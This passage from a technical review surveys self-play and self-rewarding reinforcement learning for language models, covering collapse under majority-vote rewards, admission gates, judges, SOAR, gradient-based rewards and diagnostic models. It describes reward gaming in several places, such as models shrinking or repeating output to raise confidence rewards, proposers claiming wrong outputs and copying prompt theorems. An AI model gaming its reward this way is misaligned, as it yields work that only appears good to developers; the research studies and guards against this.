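| Probability of 15 (correct) | 25% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

A real training step moves the model only part of the way. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. Under these conditions, training makes the model give the first majority answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong.

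Five rewards based on the model's own outputs were tested on Qwen3-1.7B using problems from DAPO, with settings tuned separately for each reward. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. With majority voting, performance declined gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

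Another experiment trained the model on one problem at a time, using a confidence reward instead of a vote. Across 25 problems, training changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, it mainly made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

The theory describes what happens to a single problem, but the effects on other problems can be quite different. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, then trained the model to agree with those votes. The labels stayed wrong throughout, but accuracy rose on two separate competition tests. The model can't have learned the right answers from these labels, but it may have learned the expected answer format. He and colleagues cite work by other researchers that attributes early gains from such training to this.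 An early rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-labels are correct.

The number of problems also mattered. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause collapse, but training on 512 or more did. With few problems, the model can settle on one answer to each without changing much else, after which the groups give no training signal and learning stops. Shafayat and colleagues saw this when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer on each attempt, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy held. With thousands of problems, one answer for all of them is easier to learn than a separate answer for each.

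He et al. also used the timing of the collapse to gauge how much a model would gain from ordinary training with true answers. For seven models, they recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards matched those an answer key would have given. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, this took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models with an answer key.

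### The gate or the reward?

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that preventing collapse in self-play depends more on which problems enter the training data than on the design of the reward. They call the check that admits problems the *gate*, and they varied the gate and the rewards separately.

Qwen3-4B both wrote short Python programs and predicted their outputs, as in Absolute Zero. A gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the system admitted anything it could parse.

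In some runs, the solver earned its reward by matching the program's true output. In the others, each rollout's reward was the fraction of its group of 16 that gave the same answer. Unlike under a majority vote, a minority answer still earns some reward, but the reward is again highest when all the rollouts agree.

The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The system calculated the pass rate using either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. In the second version, if the proposer claims a wrong output and the solver always finds the right one, the proposer gets the full reward because the recorded pass rate is zero.

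Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small artificial language that the model had never seen in its earlier training. The language has 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and a conditional. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result, so a program's output can't be ambiguous.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
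|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

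In Python, every run with the gate did far better than the starting model, while every run without it ended below 1%. The choice of reward mattered much less, making a difference of four points at most. Runs with and without the gate showed the same split on two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

The results for the artificial language are more mixed. With 150 test problems, the standard error is about four points, so the gains with the gate on are modest evidence of learning. The drops to 38% and 18% are too large to be chance. Without the gate, the solvers that received true answers stayed close to their starting scores.

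### Two routes to collapse

The two languages gave different results because the Python runs failed in two ways. In one, the solver was rewarded for agreement, and its rollouts converged on the same wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the rollouts agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. This collapse occurred in both languages, so it doesn't depend on quirks of Python.

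When the solver's reward used true outputs, the programs caused the trouble. Without a gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python prints a set or how it displays decimals. Such a program has several possible outputs, and only one is recorded, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still be marked wrong. The artificial language, which Pu and colleagues say acts as its own gate, can't express such programs, so solvers with true answers didn't collapse there.

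Among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this reward leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's rollouts converge more easily on one answer. The evidence is thin, though, because it compares two runs that both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the run whose proposer had true outputs finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%.

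### Is a gate enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability whatever the reward, but the gate relies on outside information. In the run where the proposer's reward was based on its own claims and the solver's on agreement, neither reward included a true answer, but executing the programs in Python still determined which ones the model could train on. R-Zero has no equivalent because its questions are written in plain language and can't be executed.

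The conclusion also fits poorly with the other collapse studies. Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues used existing competition problems with definite answers, which a good gate would presumably let through, and agreement rewards still led to collapse. Pu and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show collapse. They lasted at most 700 steps with eight problems per step, or 5,600 problems in all, counting repeats. Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on 6,400 to 9,600 before its accuracy peaked. This comparison is rough because the models and rewards differ, but it leaves open whether a gate prevents this kind of collapse or only delays it.

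A strict gate also limits the supply of new problems. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the training data. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it practised on stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440.

### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate must be by letting through a fixed share of the Python programs it would have rejected. In these runs, the proposer used its own claims and the solver used agreement.

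A 5% leak was already visible in training. The gap between agreement and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy on these problems was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but only 0.4% with a 40% leak.

The collapse didn't show up in a broader test that averaged several kinds of problem, including easier ones. At a 40% leak, the model still scored 32.9% on that test, slightly above its starting score of 31.3%. A developer who watched only this average would have seen a small improvement, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on. The gap gives an earlier warning, but calculating it requires true outputs, which a system that relies entirely on votes doesn't have.

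Pu and colleagues also tested whether a small leak is safe once the model has settled. They kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the rejected programs. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it had fallen to 42.0%, against 67.4% for the strict run. It recovered only to 48.1% by step 500. The same leak from the first step had lowered accuracy by less than one point, so either a late leak does more damage or results at this leak rate vary widely from run to run.

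## Which outside checks keep self-set difficulty useful?

Running each program in Python keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it doesn't show whether a problem is worth practising. Researchers have therefore given the proposer other guidance, including target problems, a judge's scores, measured improvement on real problems, human examples, documents and other models' answers. All of these make the proposer depend less on the solver's pass rate, but most also give it something new to exploit.

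### Target problems and a judge

In Self-Guided Self-Play, the theorem-proving system of Bailey and colleagues, the proposer writes theorems related to unproved targets and a judge scores them. The judge rates each new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives 1 for redundancy if it has unnecessary premises. The judge's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

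but never below zero, and always zero if complexity is 3 or 4. The proposer's reward is proportional to this score times 1 − s, where s is the solver's pass rate.

Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 0 and no unnecessary premises, so its score is 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the difficulty term is 0.75 and the product is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Adding unrelated alternatives might reduce the solver to one success in eight and raise the difficulty term to 0.88. But it would also raise the complexity rating to 4, so the proposer would earn nothing.

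Bailey and colleagues compared this system with the best of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which trains only on correct proofs of theorems with measured pass rates of 0.5 or less. They project a final solve rate 7% higher for self-play than for reinforcement learning alone. After 6.3 million rollouts, their 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than the almost 100 times larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B did with four attempts per target.

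That comparison favors the small model, which had made well over a thousand attempts at each target and trained on its successes. It shows that long practice on a fixed set of problems can make up for smaller size on those problems, but not that the small model is the better prover in general.

The run with ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove 1,346 of the targets in four million rollouts. Self-play proved almost 10% of these after eight million. Some of that difference comes from the longer run and from chance, since a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would have proved some theorems that the first one missed. However, self-play made steady progress on these targets from the start. As the solver came closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. This would be expected if those theorems helped the solver work up to the target,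 but it could also happen if the solver was improving at that kind of mathematics anyway.

The judge adds little computation, since it scores each theorem once while the solver attempts it eight times. But as the run without a judge showed, most of the gain probably comes from the target theorems.

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, fine-tuned on 2,048 sample reviews so that it follows the required format. The researchers developed its criteria for a bad theorem by watching a long trial run and changing the judge's instructions whenever they noticed a new flaw. The final instructions give the worst complexity rating to a conclusion that joins three or more largely unrelated clauses with "or". Unsurprisingly, such theorems stayed rare in the full system. A proposer could still exploit a flaw that the researchers hadn't seen.

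Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a judge that learns, for example from which theorems soon led to a proof of their target. But the judge's scores would then depend on the solver's progress, creating another feedback loop.

### When the solver loses variety

The judge's score has no effect when the difficulty term is zero. Bailey and colleagues also tried training the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares rollouts within a group. The solver's answers soon lost almost all their variety, so it tended to prove a theorem in all eight attempts or in none. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The projected solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

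The solver's answers stayed varied enough for the proposer to learn when the solver trained only on correct proofs of harder theorems. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could also work with a bonus for varied answers or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer who adds a judge therefore still needs to check how many pass rates lie strictly between 0 and 1.

### Measured improvement on real problems

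A more direct approach is to reward the proposer for how much its problems improve the solver. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, do this with a system called SOAR:

1. The proposer writes 256 mathematics questions with answers, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on the questions for ten steps.
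3. The system tests every copy on 64 real problems, drawn from those the original model failed in all 128 attempts.
4. Every question in a set earns the same reward, which is the copies' average accuracy on the real problems minus the solver's accuracy before training.
5. The system discards the copies and updates the proposer. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the improved copies becomes the new solver.

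The proposer never sees the real problems. It learns about them only through its rewards.

Sundaram and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and hard competition problems from the MATH, OlympiadBench and HARP collections. They kept the questions that had led to an improved solver and trained a fresh model on them together with real hard problems. The table shows the share of separate hard problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

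| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Real hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| With questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| With SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6% to 12.0% |
| With 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

Even the untrained model solved some of the problems it had failed 128 times, because its pass rate on them could be low without being zero. Using four times as many rollouts per problem, without new questions, raised the MATH result only from 9.6% to 12.4%. SOAR's questions also helped on OlympiadBench, although the proposer's rewards had come only from MATH or HARP.

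The comparison with the difficulty reward, which used Absolute Zero's formula, is less certain. On MATH, the standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for SOAR and 7.5 for the difficulty reward, about as large as the gap between the two methods. One of the three proposers trained for difficulty wrote questions that taught the solver almost nothing, while SOAR's proposers gave similar results each time. SOAR's main advantage may therefore be that it is more reliable.

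SOAR also preserved variety much better than training for difficulty did. Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of distinct kinds of question in samples of 128. The untrained proposer wrote about 35 kinds, proposers trained with SOAR wrote 32 to 35, and those trained for difficulty wrote only 11.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of SOAR's useful questions had fully correct answers and that 63% were well posed. The difficulty reward produced a higher share of correct answers (55%) but led to worse results. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a model is stuck, a question's content and structure matter more than its answer.

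Many of the wrong answers may also have had little effect, because the solver earns a reward for a wrong answer only if one of its rollouts matches it. A majority vote is more dangerous because, when it is wrong, it picks the solver's most common mistake.

SOAR's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs. Each proposer update requires 16 short training runs, and a full run for a small model took 32 GPUs 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. The reward is also coarse, since one problem out of 64 is 1.6 percentage points, so the threshold for adopting an improved solver is less than one extra problem on average. A useless question in a good set also gets the same reward as a useful one.

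The reward still depends on the solver's performance, but the proposer can't change the problems or answers that measure it. Problems with random results or needless complexity should earn nothing unless they happen to help the solver. A proposer could still learn to write questions that suit the test problems, although the gains on separate problems suggest this wasn't the main effect. In early trials, the researchers also put sample questions in the proposer's prompt, and the proposer often learned to copy them.

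### Estimating improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay* describes a way to estimate a problem's benefit without training copies of the solver. Let L be the solver's loss on correct solutions to some reference problems, where a lower loss means that the solver finds those solutions more probable. Let g be the gradient of its loss on a correct solution to a new problem. A small training step on the new problem changes the solver's weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The loss on the reference problems then falls by

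L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η × (g · g_ref),

where g_ref is the gradient of L. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. As in Ding and Ye's measure of transfer, a positive value means that practising the new problem should also help with the reference problems.

The dot product also grows with the length of g, so a problem can score well mainly because its gradient is large. In an invented model with two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, while one with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of only 1, even though its gradient matches the reference exactly. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between a problem's gradient and the reference, which is 0.6 for the first problem and 1 for the second. In a comparison with one run each, the cosine finished 2.3 points ahead in programming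 and 3.0 points ahead in mathematics, though the dot product led in mathematics until about step 160.

The gradient reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics when both ran for the same number of steps. Calculating the gradients made each step slower, so a full run took 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. When both methods had 69 GPU-hours, its lead shrank to 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. With 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead in both. The gradient reward therefore seems most useful in longer runs.

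Another run trained only the solver and averaged 48.0% in mathematics, about the same as the runs with the difficulty reward (47.7%) and below those with the gradient reward (50.4%). This is more evidence that rewarding difficulty may add little, although only one run trained the solver alone.

The researchers also built a version of SOAR, because they could find no public code. It used 109 GPU-hours for 20 proposer updates and scored 42.2% in programming and 33.2% in mathematics, below the untrained model on both. This was a single run that differed from the original method in five ways, so it is weak evidence against SOAR, but it does support the point about compute.

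In Lean, the proposer learned to copy the theorem in its prompt. The fix multiplies the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy then earns nothing, and a theorem with J = 0.6 keeps 40% of its reward.

A proposer might have evaded this penalty by renaming variables, which lowers J without changing the mathematics. The researchers checked for this by standardising the names before comparing theorems. After about 40 iterations with the penalty, 1.0% of eligible theorems were exact copies apart from their names, compared with 77.5% without it.

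With the penalty, the solver needed 93 iterations to prove as many targets as it proved in 150 with the difficulty reward, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. After 150 iterations, it had proved 2,031 targets with the penalty and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. Each method had only one run, so the saving could easily be larger or smaller in another. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradient term seems to have helped.

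Even when the proposer can't see the reference problems, the developer still has to choose ones that represent what the model should learn.

### Human examples

Another option is to leave the reward alone and change what the proposer sees. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero. R-Few uses either 1% or 5% of the 232,000 web questions in WebInstruct, which is about 2,300 or 11,600 examples.

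The proposer's prompt contains between zero and five of these examples, chosen at random. With none, the proposer works as in R-Zero and can explore freely. The solver trains on both human and generated questions from the middle of the difficulty range, and the human ones count double. The paper also describes a reward for similarity to the human examples but omits it from the reward formula and the algorithm, so the examples seem to guide the proposer only through its prompt.

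R-Few avoided some of R-Zero's loss of variety. Yu and colleagues measured variety using the different pairs of neighbouring words in the questions. For R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then rose, but mostly because the questions became much longer. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety. R-Zero's later questions were also harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the questions' length rather than deeper reasoning.

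On Qwen3-8B, R-Few averaged 55.1% over nine benchmarks with 1% of the human data and 56.7% with 5%, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero. General-Reasoner, a model trained on all 232,000 questions, scored 56.0%. On Qwen3-4B, R-Few's best result was 50.7%, below General-Reasoner's 54.3%.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better generated questions, because the solver was also trained on the human ones. Training a model on only the 11,600 human questions would have helped separate the two effects.

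R-Few leaves most of the self-reference in place. Agreement among the solver's answers still sets the proposer's reward, and a majority vote still provides the answers to the generated questions. Human examples make the proposer more likely to write normal questions, but they can't correct a vote for the wrong answer.

### Documents

In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer writes each question from a document in a large collection, and the correct answer comes from that document instead of a vote. The proposer therefore has information that the solver doesn't, and the collection is large enough to provide new material almost indefinitely.

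Yu and colleagues give the reward for a valid question as

exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02),

where v is the variance of the solver's results. If each answer is simply right or wrong, v is s(1 − s), and the reward is 1 when half the answers are right. It is 0.82 with two correct answers out of eight, 0.37 with one and 0.04 with none. Difficulty still determines the reward, but the pass rate now measures correctness rather than agreement, provided that the document is accurate and the proposer extracts the answer properly.

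SPICE and R-Few are hard to rank because the reported scores for SPICE differ. Yu and colleagues list SPICE at 55.4% on Qwen3-8B and 51.4% on Qwen3-4B, using figures from SPICE's developers. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) list it at 53.9% and 50.2%, using figures from another paper. On Qwen3-8B, the first score puts SPICE slightly above R-Few with 1% of the human data, and the second puts it below.

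Documents prevent the solver from setting its own answers, but they don't ensure that a question is useful. A proposer could still earn the full reward by asking about obscure facts that the solver guesses correctly half the time.

### Disagreement among several solvers

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) rewards questions on which different solvers disagree. It extends R-Zero with three solvers: the trained Qwen3-4B model, the same model with more random sampling, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each solver answers a question ten times, and its most common answer becomes its vote. The disagreement score is the entropy of the three votes, scaled to be 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. The method adds half of this score to R-Zero's usual uncertainty reward, which it now calculates from all 30 answers.

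For the digit-sum problem, suppose both Qwen solvers always answer 21 and Llama always answers 15. With Qwen alone, R-Zero's reward would be zero because the answers never vary. The three solvers together give an uncertainty reward of 0.33 and a disagreement bonus of 0.29, for a total of 0.62 before any penalty for repetition. The proposer can therefore earn a reward for a question that Qwen consistently gets wrong.

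After training on the new questions, Qwen3-4B scored an average of 1.3 points higher on three sets of competition mathematics problems than it did after training with R-Zero, and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K. The new method had an extra round of proposer training, so the comparison isn't fully matched. Computing the proposer's rewards also takes about three times as many GPU-hours. Selvendran and Zhang tested only one round, so they don't know whether disagreement prevents the decline seen in R-Zero's later rounds.

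Vague questions can look hard to a single solver, and they may also earn the disagreement bonus. Two of the three solvers share weights, so they make many of the same mistakes. Disagreement affects only which questions the proposer learns to write, and the solver still trains on majority-vote answers.

### A second model that diagnoses mistakes

Wei, Ding and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, uses a separate, frozen model to identify what the solver should practise. This diagnostic model compares a failed rollout with a successful one on the same question, looks for the first difference in reasoning, and records the likely mistake, such as not checking whether a solution satisfies the original equation. The proposer then writes some questions about the recorded mistakes and others without a specific target. DiagEvo keeps R-Zero's reward for the proposer.

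DiagEvo also has a stricter filter for pseudo-labels, which requires the most common answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next one. After five rounds, the researchers tested solvers from different versions of the system on the same 200 questions. The majority answer was correct on 75% of the questions for the full system, 72% without the stricter filter, and 65% when the recorded mistakes were removed as well.

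On the same nine benchmarks, DiagEvo raised Qwen3-8B's average to 57.4%, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero. The diagnostic model had 4 billion parameters and accounted for 5.7% of the training time. Replacing it with a 235-billion-parameter model added 0.8 points, so the gains don't seem to depend on knowledge from a much stronger model.

But the diagnostic model doesn't have the correct answer. In the digit-sum example, 21 had five votes and 15 had two, so 21 passes the 1.6 test. A rollout that correctly excludes numbers with a leading zero then counts as a failure, and the diagnostic model may record that exclusion as a mistake. DiagEvo also treats a mistake as mastered when the solver's answers to related questions mostly agree, even if they are wrong.

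DiagEvo delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh. Without the recorded mistakes, the average peaked at 69.5% in the third round and fell to 68.0%. Wei, Ding and colleagues chose which round's model to keep by testing each one on 600 questions with known answers. They could not have told when to stop from the agreement among the solver's own answers.
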